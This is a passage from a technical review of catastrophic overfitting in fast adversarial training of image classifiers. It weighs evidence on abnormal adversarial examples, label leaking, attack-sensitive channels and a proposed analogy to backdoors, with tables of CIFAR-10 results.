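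The number of AAEs rose 19-fold at epoch 9 and peaked at epoch 10, at about 66 times its level before the collapse. It stayed high for the rest of training. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 iterations, while the number of AAEs per iteration rose from 0 to 70.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the attack step changed the network's output, using the change in loss as a measure of confidence. Before the collapse, the step lowered the loss on AAEs only slightly. The average drop was 17 times as large at epoch 9 and 43 times as large at epoch 10. With the 66-fold rise in the number of AAEs, the total loss reduction on them grew nearly 3,000-fold. It had been too small to affect the average over all training examples, but now it had a strong effect.

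The second measure was the squared distance between the network's logits (the raw class scores it turns into probabilities) before and after the step. Before the collapse, the step changed the logits of AAEs and normal examples by similar amounts. The change for AAEs then grew 13-fold at epoch 9 and about 62-fold at its peak. The change for normal examples increased one epoch later and remained about half as large as for AAEs.

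Lin and colleagues take this lag as a sign that the distortion comes mainly from the AAEs and then spreads to normal examples. However, an image can switch groups, because the definition is applied again each time the network processes it. If the distortion reached some images in epoch 9 and the rest in epoch 10, the images it reached first would tend to count as AAEs, and the normal examples would appear to lag behind even if training on the AAEs had no effect on them.

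Pan found that images lost robustness at different times during the collapse, which fits this alternative. In FGSM training at ε = 8/255, 16% of the validation images that the network had classified robustly lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images that the network had classified by a small margin before the collapse. A second, independently trained network lost robustness on the images in a partly similar order (rank correlation 0.48). Because these were validation images, an image can fail earlier than others even if the network never trained on it.

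### The vicious circle

The proposed explanation has three steps:

1. The network's decision boundary is slightly distorted, so the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples.
2. Training on these AAEs distorts the boundary further.
3. The attack step then lowers the loss on more examples, and the cycle repeats.

Training on an AAE might do harm by widening the gap between the loss at the start of the step and the loss at the end. In the example whose loss falls from 0.9 to 0.4, training lowers the 0.4 but does not directly lower the 0.9 or the higher loss in between, so the gap could grow. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a conceptual diagram and do not derive it from the training equations.

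Such a feedback loop would explain why the collapse is so sudden. If each AAE leads to more than one new AAE, their number grows faster and faster, and a network that was stable for many epochs can fail within a few iterations. The loop is also consistent with the effect of the budget, since a longer step is more likely to go past the point where the loss starts to fall.

But a few AAEs can have only a limited direct effect on the network's weights. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct class's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that class. This is 0.33 for an AAE with a loss of 0.4, less than half the 0.78 for a normal example with a loss of 1.5. Early on, a batch also contains few AAEs. They could still matter if they all moved the weights in the same harmful direction, but we cannot tell from the counts whether they do.

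### Training without the abnormal examples

The most direct test of the loop is to break its second step. Lin and colleagues did this by removing the AAEs from training and updating the network only on normal examples. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The delay supports the claim that training on AAEs speeds up the distortion. If AAEs were only a by-product of the distortion, removing them should have made little difference. But the support is limited, because Lin and colleagues report neither the length of the delay nor how it varied between random seeds. In Pan's FGSM runs, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21 depending on the seed, so a delay of an epoch or two could be chance. Removing AAEs also leaves the network with fewer examples per update and takes out many with low loss. The over-memorisation study prevented a complete collapse on CIFAR-10 by removing low-loss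 images, without checking whether the attack had lowered their loss. Removing equally many normal examples with similar losses would help to separate these effects from that of the AAEs themselves.

The network later collapsed even though it was no longer training on AAEs, so training on them is not necessary for CO. The distortion can grow in some other way, and the vicious circle can at most accelerate it.

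Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that AAEs result from a distorted classifier and that leaving them out of training does not make the classifier smoother. They therefore kept the AAEs in the training data and added a penalty that makes the network less likely to produce them.

### How the penalty works

The penalty is called Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization (AAER). For a batch of m examples that includes n AAEs, it is

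$$\text{AAER} = \lambda_1 \frac{n}{m}\,\Big(\lambda_2\, C + \lambda_3 \max(D_{\text{AAE}} - D_{\text{NAE}},\, 0)\Big)$$

and the network minimises the sum of this penalty and the usual training loss. Each part corresponds to one of the changes that Lin and colleagues saw during the collapse.

- The fraction n/m is the share of AAEs in the batch.
- C is the average amount by which the attack step lowers the loss on AAEs.
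- D_AAE and D_NAE are the average squared changes in the logits of AAEs and normal examples. The penalty applies only if the logits of AAEs change more, so it does not push their change below that of normal examples.
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of the parts. Lin and colleagues keep λ₁ at 1.

Take a made-up batch of 100 examples with four AAEs. Suppose that the step lowers the loss on the AAEs by 0.5 on average, and that the squared change in logits is 6 for AAEs and 2 for normal examples. With λ₂ = 7 and λ₃ = 3.25, the values for RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the penalty is

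$$0.04 \times (7 \times 0.5 + 3.25 \times 4) = 0.66$$

If 70 of the 100 examples were AAEs and the averages stayed the same, the penalty would be 11.55.

The share of AAEs multiplies the other two parts, which makes the penalty on output changes stronger when AAEs are common and removes it when there are none. The share could hardly work as a penalty by itself, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights. A count changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

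The loss part also does more than its description suggests. Multiplying an average over n examples by n/m gives a sum over the AAEs divided by m, which is how each example enters the usual training loss. With λ₂ = 7, an AAE therefore contributes

$$L_{\text{after}} + 7\,(L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}) = 7\,L_{\text{before}} - 6\,L_{\text{after}}$$

apart from the logit part. Ordinary training lowers the loss after the attack step. Here training lowers the loss before the step and raises it afterwards, until the example is no longer an AAE. This reversal occurs whenever λ₂ is above 1, as it was in all the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 settings.

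### Does the penalty prevent the collapse?

Lin and colleagues added the penalty to RS-FGSM and to N-FGSM, which starts from a wider range of random points. They chose the penalty's strength for each setting, and it prevented the collapse in all the main experiments. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, averaged over three seeds.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
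|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-FGSM with AAER | 43.22% | 26.75% | 17.03% | 5.37% |
| N-FGSM | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% | 6.78% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 44.79% | 30.76% | 20.18% | 8.46% |
| GradAlign | 44.82% | 30.05% | 19.60% | 7.89% |
| Two-step PGD | 42.97% | 28.63% | 18.52% | 3.77% |
| Ten-step PGD (20 steps at 32/255) | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |

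The figure for N-FGSM at 32/255 may be too favourable. Its accuracy under 50-step PGD averaged 8.30% with a standard deviation of 7.85, so at least one run must have been close to collapse. Yet the AutoAttack results hardly varied between seeds.

AAER helps most where the original method collapses. Plain FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under 50-step PGD at all four budgets. With AAER, it reached 46.66% at 8/255 and 24.12% at 16/255. AAER also prevented the collapse of RS-FGSM in a larger WideResNet-34, on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-100, and in runs of 200 epochs. Where N-FGSM was already stable, adding AAER usually gained less than a point. At 12/255 and above, N-FGSM alone was more robust than RS-FGSM with AAER.

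Pan and Yao did not find even this small gain when they reimplemented the methods in a common framework. At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM with AAER had 47.38% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.77% for N-FGSM alone. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 22.74% with AAER and 24.86% without it. Their training differed in several ways, including the use of 100 epochs, averaged weights and softened labels. Softened labels change the size of the losses, so the original penalty strengths may have suited this setup less well. The comparison does not test whether AAER prevents CO, because they kept each run's best checkpoint and N-FGSM alone was stable at this budget.

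AAER is cheap. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 11.2 seconds, compared with 11.0 for RS-FGSM, 36.1 for GradAlign and 59.1 for ten-step PGD.

Its main practical weakness is that it needs tuning. Lin and colleagues chose λ₂ and λ₃ separately for different budgets, datasets and starting methods. On CIFAR-10, λ₃ ranged from 0.15 for N-FGSM at 8/255 to 3.5 for plain FGSM at 12/255 and 16/255. With RS-FGSM at 16/255, training was stable at λ₃ = 3.25 but collapsed at 2.25, and higher values reduced clean accuracy. The method was less sensitive to λ₂. Doubling it from 7 to 14 left robust accuracy about the same but lowered clean accuracy.

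### Which part of the penalty matters?

To find out which parts were necessary, Lin and colleagues trained networks with every combination of them, using RS-FGSM at ε = 16/255.

| Parts of the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AAEs | 75.14% | 0.00% |
| Loss | 77.22% | 0.00% |
| Logits | 13.61% | 9.77% |
| Share and loss | 76.19% | 0.00% |
| Share and logits | 56.65% | 23.29% |
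| Loss and logits | 16.68% | 12.56% |
| All three | 64.56% | 23.87% |

Every network trained without the logit part collapsed. The share and the logit part together gave almost the full robust accuracy, and adding the loss part mainly raised clean accuracy.

Without the share of AAEs in the penalty, clean accuracy was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Lin and colleagues conclude that the logit part alone does not measure the distortion well enough. A simpler explanation is that leaving out the share made the penalty too strong. In the batch with four AAEs, this would raise the weight on the logit part from 0.04 to 1, a factor of 25. Unless λ₃ was reduced, the ablation changed the strength of the penalty as well as its form.

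These results weaken the case that AAEs drive the collapse. An AAE is by definition an example whose loss falls under the attack, and the loss part penalises that fall. If AAEs drove the collapse, this penalty should have helped, but robust accuracy was still 0.00%, with or without the share as a weight. The training that worked also limited how much the attack could change the logits, which makes the network smoother around AAEs. AAER may therefore work for much the same reason as GradAlign, with AAEs showing where the network needs smoothing. This conclusion would be firmer if we knew how much the loss part had reduced the number of AAEs in the runs that collapsed.

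One comparison by Lin and colleagues supports targeting AAEs. They combined RS-FGSM with adversarial logit pairing (ALP), an older method that penalises the difference between the logits of clean and perturbed images for all examples. This combination collapsed at budgets of 12/255 and above. However, they tried only the same two ALP strengths at every budget, whereas they tuned AAER for each budget. A stronger ALP penalty might also have prevented the collapse.

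### Cause or symptom?

The main objection to the vicious circle is that an already distorted network produces the AAEs, so their number could rise with the distortion and the collapse without contributing to either. The 18 iterations in epoch 9 do not show whether this is the case, because robust accuracy and the number of AAEs changed together. If anything, they are evidence against AAEs as the trigger, because the number of AAEs started at 0 when robust accuracy was at its peak, leaving few to train on when accuracy began to fall.

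Pan's measurements suggest that the network changes well before it loses its robustness. During FGSM training at ε = 8/255, Pan compared the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack every 50 batches. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy against PGD-10 dropped only afterwards. So the training attack was getting worse at finding damaging perturbations while the network still looked robust. AAEs are a likely result, since a step in a poor direction is less likely to raise the loss. However, Pan did not count AAEs, and they might also have been increasing during those batches. Counting them in the same run would show whether they increase before or after the direction changes.

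There is also evidence that AAEs and collapse can occur separately. Lin and colleagues found AAEs in networks trained with multi-step attacks too. Such training did not collapse in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so AAEs alone are not enough to set off a runaway loop. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with single DeepFool steps, and it collapsed even though larger perturbations still did more damage than smaller ones. The attack generally still worked in the intended direction, so AAEs were probably uncommon in that network. This collapse was slower and involved a different attack, so it does not rule out a role for AAEs in FGSM training.

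A stronger test would increase the proposed cause instead of removing it. Researchers could give extra weight to the few AAEs that appear in a stable run, and in a second run give the same extra weight to normal examples with similar losses. If only the first run collapsed, that would be good evidence that training on AAEs can start the collapse.

Lin now gives AAEs a smaller role. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), repeats the experiments, with the same numbers, and the vicious circle, but describes the first AAEs as an early indicator of distortion. It attributes the initial distortion to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which the same group had found mainly in the network's earlier layers. On this view, the shortcuts start the collapse and training on AAEs speeds it up, which also fits the result of the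 removal experiment.

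## Does the network learn to read the label from the attack?

The network does learn to read the label from the attack when the perturbation budget is large. After a collapse at ε = 16/255, a network can predict whichever label FGSM used to compute the perturbation, even a wrong one, more than 90% of the time. At ε = 8/255, it can do so at most about 40% of the time. It is less certain that this ability causes the collapse, because it may develop afterwards.

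### How can a perturbation contain the label?

FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss. For cross-entropy loss, the input gradient for label y is

$$g_y = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k \;-\; \nabla_x z_y$$

where z_k is the logit of class k and p_k is its probability. The first term is the same for every label, but the second is not. The perturbation for "cat" therefore differs from the perturbation for "dog" on the same image, and anything that can tell them apart can recover the label.

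Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that their FGSM-trained networks could be more accurate on attacked images than on unmodified ones. They called this label leaking and attributed it to the simple, predictable change that a one-step attack makes to an image. They advised against using the true label in such attacks. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang, 2019) treats label leaking as a known problem of one-step attacks and tries to avoid it by pushing each image towards the most confusing wrong class.

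It may seem odd that a network can benefit from a perturbation designed to lower the score of the correct class. A linear classifier can't, but a curved one can. For a made-up example, suppose that a network computes a single number a from the image, and that an attacker can change a by up to 1. The network predicts class +1 if the score

$$S(a) = a\,(1 - 4a^2)$$

is positive, and class −1 if it is negative. Take an image of class +1 with a = 0.2. The score rises with a at that point, so FGSM lowers a if it is given the label +1 and raises a if it is given the label −1.

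| Input | a | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.2 | 0.17 | +1 |
| Perturbation of size 0.4, label +1 | −0.2 | −0.17 | −1 |
| Full-size perturbation, label +1 | −0.8 | 1.25 | +1 |
| Full-size perturbation, label −1 | 1.2 | −5.71 | −1 |

The full-size perturbation makes the network predict the label that FGSM was given, whether or not that label is correct. A smaller perturbation in the same direction makes the network misclassify the image, so the image also has a distorted interval. In this example, the distortion and the label reading both describe how the network's output changes as the perturbation grows in that direction.

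PGD also uses the true label, but with small steps it would stop near a = −0.29. The score there is about −0.19, lower than at any nearby point, and the network would misclassify the input. A careful attack would avoid perturbations that help the network find the label.

### The random-label test

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, a 2023 workshop paper by He, Li and colleagues, bases its explanation of catastrophic overfitting on this idea. It divides a single-step adversarial example into data-information, which comes from the image, and self-information, which comes from the network's own weights through the gradient. The label influences the self-information because it determines which class's score the attack lowers. The paper's term for a network learning to classify by self-information is "self-fitting".

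The network receives the image and the perturbation as a single sum, so the two are hard to separate directly. He and colleagues instead kept each image but gave it a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network predicted it. Without an attack, this rate should be 10% on CIFAR-10. A working attack should push it below 10%, because the perturbation is meant to make the given label less likely.

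A ResNet18 trained with plain FGSM for 100 epochs collapsed at epoch 23 with ε = 8/255 and at epoch 10 with ε = 16/255. After the collapse, the random-label figure reached about 40% with ε = 8/255 and over 90% with ε = 16/255. The results were similar on training and test images.

At 16/255, this is good evidence that the perturbation determines the prediction, because the image was the same and only the label given to the attack changed. The evidence is weaker at 8/255. A collapsed network at that budget had 99.3% accuracy under ordinary FGSM, where the image and the perturbation indicate the same class. When the two indicated different classes, the network usually did not predict the perturbation's class. So the network probably combines the two, and self-information alone can't explain its predictions.

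The timing also leaves cause and effect unclear. In the ResNet18, robustness disappeared suddenly, but the random-label figure rose gradually after the collapse, so the network may first have become vulnerable to PGD and then learned to make better use of the perturbations. In a larger WideResNet, however, the figure rose quickly along with FGSM accuracy. One measurement per epoch is too few to tell which change came first. Running the test every few batches during the collapse would help determine the order.

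Self-fitting explains why varied starting points are not enough to prevent CO. He and colleagues began each attack with seven PGD steps and then added the single FGSM step at ε = 16/255, but that last step still contained information about the label. Training was unstable, and the network sometimes regained robustness but eventually collapsed.

Multi-step attacks can have the same problem if their steps are large. With ε = 16/255 and a step size of 12/255 or more, PGD training also collapsed, and adding steps did not help. Using multiple steps therefore protects a network only if each step is small enough to follow the loss surface.

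### One channel that responds to the attack

He and colleagues next looked for the part of the network that responds to self-information. They examined the 64 channels of the ResNet18's first layer, each of which applies its own filter to the image, and measured how much each channel's output varied across all FGSM training examples. After the collapse, a few channels varied much more than before, and many others hardly varied. The most variable channels also tended to respond to high frequencies.

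They then removed the most variable channel from a network that had collapsed at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.3%. In a network that had not collapsed, removing the most variable channel changed clean, FGSM and PGD accuracy by less than three points each.

The channel is necessary for the collapsed network's success against FGSM, but removing it still left accuracy under PGD close to zero. The experiment therefore better explains why FGSM stops working than why PGD succeeds. Training the pruned network further restored robustness for some epochs before it collapsed again, which suggests that the channel had been keeping FGSM from producing useful training examples.

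The separation was less clear in the WideResNet, whose first layer has only 16 channels. Removing one channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 10.4 points.

### Are there separate pathways for image and attack?

In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that variance is a poor way to find these channels, because a channel that carries information about the image can also vary a lot. They instead compared each channel's activations for a clean image with those for its attacked version, because a channel that responds mainly to the attack should show a large difference.

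The experiment used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-MEP, a method that starts each attack from a running average of earlier perturbations. At a training budget of 12/255, the activation differences in the first three of five selected places in the network stayed small until the collapse and then jumped. The jump was concentrated in a few channels, which were the same for different images.

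Setting the channels with the largest differences to zero made the collapsed network classify many adversarial examples correctly, with little loss of clean accuracy. Removing the same number of high-variance channels worked less well. When the researchers lowered the threshold and removed many more channels, clean accuracy fell sharply. They concluded that the attack masks the information about the image by raising the values in a few pathways, rather than destroying it. They also noted that the pathways can't be separated completely, since removing any of them has some effect on clean accuracy.

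However, this test evaluated the network with channels removed on adversarial examples made for the original network. An attacker who computed new perturbations for the reduced network might well have succeeded. The test shows that the old perturbations depended on those channels, but it doesn't show that the remaining network is robust.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by penalising the difference between the activations for the FGSM example and those for its random starting point. This worked at only one of the five places, labelled B, and only when the penalty was strong enough. The penalty covered all the channels at that place, so it smoothed the network's response in general, and its success is therefore not specific evidence for an attack pathway.

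The opposite experiment is more informative. At a training budget of 8/255, where FGSM-MEP is stable, they selected the channels with the largest activation differences at B. They then trained the network to enlarge these differences and to classify the adversarial examples correctly without those channels. Training collapsed with 10% of the channels selected but not with 1%, and it failed to converge with 20%.

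So enlarging the response of some channels to the attack can induce CO. This is one of the few experiments to produce a collapse by increasing a proposed internal cause. But the added loss directly rewards the network for being sensitive to the attack. Ordinary FGSM training has no such reward, so the experiment does not explain why that training would produce those pathways by itself.

### Does added noise make a collapsed network robust?

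Zhao and colleagues then suggested that preventing CO may be unnecessary. If the attack acts mainly through its own pathway, disrupting the attack should leave the information about the image available. They disrupted the attack by adding random noise of up to 16/255 to every pixel value at test time.

The table compares collapsed FGSM-MEP networks with networks stabilised by the activation penalty. All of them received the noise, and the test budget was 16/255.

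| Network | Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 10/255 | 88.91% | 58.45% | 38.63% | 19.45% |
| Stable | 10/255 | 76.73% | 39.59% | 28.61% | 20.07% |
| Collapsed | 16/255 | 88.45% | 66.27% | 58.48% | 43.53% |
| Stable | 16/255 | 64.08% | 42.56% | 36.83% | 27.37% |

As with FGSM-MEP, noise raised the PGD-50 accuracy of a network that had collapsed under RS-FGSM training at 16/255, from 0.16% to 46.55%. Noise did not help a network trained only on clean images, which still scored 0.00%.

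These figures do not establish that the collapsed networks are robust, because the main text reports no attack adapted to the noise. An attacker who knows that random noise is added can average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image and search for a perturbation that works for most of them. Perturbations computed without the noise may fail only because they are fragile, and a slightly different perturbation might still work when the noise is added.

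The published results already give some reason for caution. The accuracy of the collapsed network trained at 10/255 fell by almost 20 points between PGD-10 and PGD-50, and by almost as much again under AutoAttack, which eliminated its large lead over the stable network. The network trained at 16/255 kept a 16-point lead under AutoAttack, so it is the better candidate for an adaptive test.

In a further test by Zhao and colleagues, adversarial examples made for stable networks had little effect on a collapsed one, but examples made for another network are usually weaker than a direct attack. In a second test, networks trained on noisy images gained much less robustness. Familiarity with noise is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this test doesn't replace an attack that takes the noise into account.

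### Is catastrophic overfitting a weak backdoor?

Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare the attack pathway to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and labels them all as one class. The network learns to predict that class whenever an image contains the trigger, and otherwise works normally. In an unlearnable dataset, the perturbations added to the training images act like triggers for the correct classes.

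The authors argue that backdoor attacks, unlearnable data and CO are all forms of "trigger overfitting". A collapsed network is vulnerable to other attacks but accurate on FGSM examples, just as a backdoored network is accurate on images with the trigger. They consider CO most similar to unlearnable data, because the perturbation indicates the correct class in both.

CO differs from training on unlearnable data mainly in clean accuracy. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with class-wise unlearnable perturbations of 6/255 had 10.05% clean accuracy, no better than guessing. A network that had collapsed under FGSM-MEP training had 88.07%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this gap to trigger strength, since very weak unlearnable perturbations also leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. They therefore call CO a weak-trigger variant of unlearnable data.

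The analogy is useful because it suggests treatments, but it leaves out an important difference in how the perturbations arise. In unlearnable data they are fixed before training starts, whereas in FGSM training they depend on the network's current weights. The supposed trigger can therefore change at every update, and the network has to keep producing a signal that it can also recognise.

To test for triggers, the authors kept a running average of the FGSM sign vectors for each class. Let δ be the sign vector for an image of class t, and let m_t be the average for that class. They added the auxiliary loss

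$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\alpha\,\|\delta - m_t\|_2$$

Lowering this auxiliary loss moves each perturbation away from its class average. If the network relied on a perturbation pattern common to all images of a class, the loss should discourage that pattern.

The paper also adapts two kinds of treatment from work on backdoors. The first is fine-tuning: once training had collapsed, the authors trained the network on clean images for one epoch. The second is a penalty on outlying weights, which they found in collapsed networks but not in stable ones. For each convolutional layer, they computed the average absolute weight w̄ and penalised every weight w by approximately

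$$|w - \bar{w}|\, \exp\!\left(\frac{|w - \bar{w}|}{\bar{w}} - 10\right)$$

The exponential concentrates the penalty on weights far from w̄. The exponential factor is about 0.0003 for a weight that differs from w̄ by twice the average, 1 at ten times the average, and 7.4 at twelve times.

The table gives results at the end of RS-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 at ε = 16/255.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
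|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Auxiliary loss | 73.34% | 33.99% | 14.76% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images | 73.79% | 34.35% | 15.11% |
| Fine-tuning only some layers on clean images | 78.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Weight-outlier penalty | 74.84% | 36.21% | 15.70% |

The auxiliary loss also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 and with FGSM-MEP, for which the authors made it 100 times as strong.

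Fine-tuning the whole network worked in all three runs, but the collapse reportedly tends to return, so the stable final results may depend on repeating the fine-tuning. Clean images contain no attack, so this epoch does not reinforce the network's response to one. That fits the backdoor account, but the epoch could also help simply by moving the weights away from the collapsed state. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) had found that a few batches of PGD training during a collapse allow FGSM training to recover. Since both clean images and strong adversarial examples can interrupt the collapse, recovery is weak evidence of what the network had learned.

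The weight-outlier penalty kept training stable in all three runs. Ordinary ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises all large weights, did not prevent the loss of robustness. Clipping the outlying weights helped for a time, but training could collapse again. The outliers therefore seem to matter, but the idea that they form the attack pathway is only a hypothesis. Other studies also look for the cause in the weights. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, by Lin et al., focuses on the earlier layers, and Pan attributes the collapse to weight drift.

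The authors also applied the penalty to networks trained on class-wise unlearnable data, to see whether the two problems share a mechanism.

| Size of the unlearnable perturbations | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, weight-outlier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% |
| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% |

The results at 4/255 and 6/255 support the analogy, since a remedy for CO also worked on data with known triggers. The remedy worked much less well at 8/255. The paper's explanation is that a strong perturbation can be linked to a label without any outlying weights. If so, outliers are not a general sign that a network relies on a trigger, and finding them in a collapsed network does not prove that it relies on one.

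### Does the label information transfer between images?

A trigger in the usual sense should work on any image. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (Pan, 2025) tests whether FGSM perturbations do. It computes a perturbation for a chosen label on one source image, such as a uniform grey square, and applies it to other images.

The results are two percentages, P_abnormal and P_dominate. From their names and values, P_abnormal appears to be the share of images for which the chosen label becomes more probable, and P_dominate the share that the network classifies as that label. If these definitions are right, the percentages should be about 50% and 10% when nothing transfers. The table gives means and standard deviations for collapsed ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10.

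| Source image | P_abnormal, 16/255 | P_dominate, 16/255 | P_abnormal, 8/255 | P_dominate, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey square | 81.8 ± 20.0% | 44.5 ± 27.4% | 53.5 ± 4.1% | 10.5 ± 0.6% |
| Average training image | 81.4 ± 20.5% | 45.5 ± 28.4% | 53.8 ± 4.3% | 10.6 ± 0.7% |
| One test photograph | 73.1 ± 19.0% | 26.1 ± 15.0% | 51.2 ± 0.5% | 10.1 ± 0.1% |
| Random noise | 50.7 ± 2.4% | 11.1 ± 1.7% | 48.7 ± 0.9% | 9.9 ± 0.1% |

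At 16/255, some label information transfers, especially from plain images, though the amount varies greatly between runs. At 8/255, hardly any does. Training with the same settings collapses at both budgets, so CO does not require a trigger that works on any image, at least if these source images would have revealed one. This also helps explain the random-label figure of about 40% at 8/255. The perturbations do contain label information there, but each one seems to work mainly on the image it was computed for.

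The paper uses the transferable part in a training method called label information elimination training (LIET). LIET first computes a perturbation for each class on a grey image. It then randomly adds or subtracts the correct class's perturbation from each training image and computes the FGSM gradient at the resulting point. This is meant to keep the label information out of the new perturbation. LIET also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, and uses softened labels.

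On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, LIET had 25.22% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 16/255, compared with 22.50% for N-FGSM and 0.00% for plain FGSM. PGD training with averaged weights reached 25.09%. At 8/255, LIET reached 50.01%, close to the 49.73% of FGSM-PGI, an older method that starts from earlier perturbations.

At 8/255, Pan and Yao obtained similar scores for LIET (49.99%) and FGSM-PGI (49.89%). Their benchmark may not be an independent check, since its first author and LIET's are both named Pan. The similar scores are unsurprising if there is little transferable label information to remove at that budget. LIET's lead over N-FGSM at 16/255 fits the theory better, but its output penalty could also be responsible.

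### Do the perturbations still differ between classes?

The evidence for class-specific triggers appears to conflict. Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the FGSM perturbations for different classes at ε = 16/255. In a stable network, the perturbations differed clearly between classes. After the collapse, the measured distance between classes was zero, and the classes overlapped completely in a two-dimensional plot. They inferred that a separate attack pathway dominates the gradient, yet they also concluded that the perturbations contain a trigger for each class.

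The injection experiments suggest the same conclusion as the overlap, since the perturbations stopped resembling the planted class patterns after the collapse. The 2026 paper also reports that perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, whereas a shared trigger would tend to make them more alike.

A trigger that is weak and spread over many pixels could reconcile these results. Suppose that each class has a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and that every perturbation agrees with its class's pattern at 55% of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The cosine between a perturbation and its class pattern is then 0.10, but the average cosine between two perturbations of the same class is only 0.01, which is smaller than the chance variation of about 0.018 if the pixels are independent. Comparing pairs of perturbations would therefore reveal almost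 nothing, while a filter matched to the pattern could identify the class nearly every time.

Zhao and colleagues say something similar, that triggers make up only a small part of the perturbations under FGSM-MEP. But a distance of exactly zero would rule out even a weak trigger, because the perturbations would have the same distribution for every class. The explanation works only if the distance was nonzero but too small to show up, or if the measurement left out some dimensions.

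Another possibility is that the perturbation encodes the label differently for each image. Suppose there are two classes and the network assigns each image a code of +1 or −1, unrelated to its class. If the perturbation contains a fixed pattern multiplied by both the code and the label, both signs of the pattern are equally common in each class, so the perturbations of the two classes overlap completely. But a network that also receives the image can compute the code and recover the label. This would fit the random-label results and the lack of transfer at 8/255 without any class-wide trigger.

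Three measurements on the same collapsed network could distinguish these possibilities.

| Measurement | Expected with a class-wide trigger | Expected with an image-specific code |
|---|---|---|
| Train a separate classifier to predict the label from the perturbation alone | Better than guessing on new perturbations | No better than guessing |
| Average the perturbations of each class and add the result to new images | The network tends to predict that class | Little effect |
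| Move a perturbation from one image to another | It still favours its label | It loses its effect |

The LIET paper's transfer test is a version of the third measurement. Its results are more consistent with a partly class-wide signal at 16/255 and an image-specific one at 8/255. Zhao and colleagues did not extract their triggers or try to induce CO with them, and leave both to future work.

The injection results are consistent with both possibilities. The perturbations stopped matching one known set of patterns, but they could still carry label information in other directions. They had shifted to high frequencies, the same range that He and colleagues' most variable channels responded to. Applying the random-label test to networks trained on injected data would show whether the apparent noise still carries the label.

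### Does the auxiliary loss show that triggers exist?

The success of the auxiliary loss is only indirect evidence that triggers exist, although Zhao and colleagues regard it as confirmation. Many penalties that change the input gradient prevent CO, and one of them, GradAlign, does so without using class averages.

The timing of the penalty is also a problem for this interpretation. In the paper's experiments, perturbations are clearly separated by class while the network is stable and overlap after the collapse. A penalty on similarity within a class should therefore be largest before the collapse, when the perturbations are still effective. It may prevent CO by changing the gradients of a stable network rather than by removing a trigger that a collapsing network would use.

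The auxiliary loss depends on the weights through the sign of the gradient. The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation would give the weights no training signal from this loss. Any implementation that affects training needs a smooth substitute for the sign, and the formulas do not specify one. If the substitute were the gradient itself, the loss would directly regularise the input gradient, which would make it harder to attribute the result to triggers.

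To test whether the class averages matter, researchers could replace each class's average with that of a randomly chosen class, or with a single average for all classes, while keeping the penalty equally strong. If training still avoided the collapse, the protection would not depend on class-specific triggers. If only the correct averages prevented the collapse, the case for triggers would be much stronger, particularly if adding those averages to new images also made a collapsed network predict the corresponding classes.

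## Where in the network does the change occur?

The change appears first in the network's early layers and then spreads beyond them, and nobody has traced it to a small set of weights. Lin et al. compared individual layers before, during and after a collapse, while Pan saved all the weights every 100 batches during one. They disagree about why the weights change. Lin et al. argue that the network learns a shortcut that works against the training attack, while Pan argues that the weights drift away from a robust solution because the training loss hardly changes along the way.

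### Sensitivity, layer by layer

Lin et al. trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with RS-FGSM at ε = 16/255 and examined it at peak robustness, during the collapse and afterward. At each stage, they added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time (layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) and measured how much the loss changed.

At peak robustness, noise had little effect in any of these layers and affected the early ones least. When robustness began to fall, the early layers became more sensitive while the later ones changed only slightly. After the collapse, the early layers were much more sensitive than the later ones.

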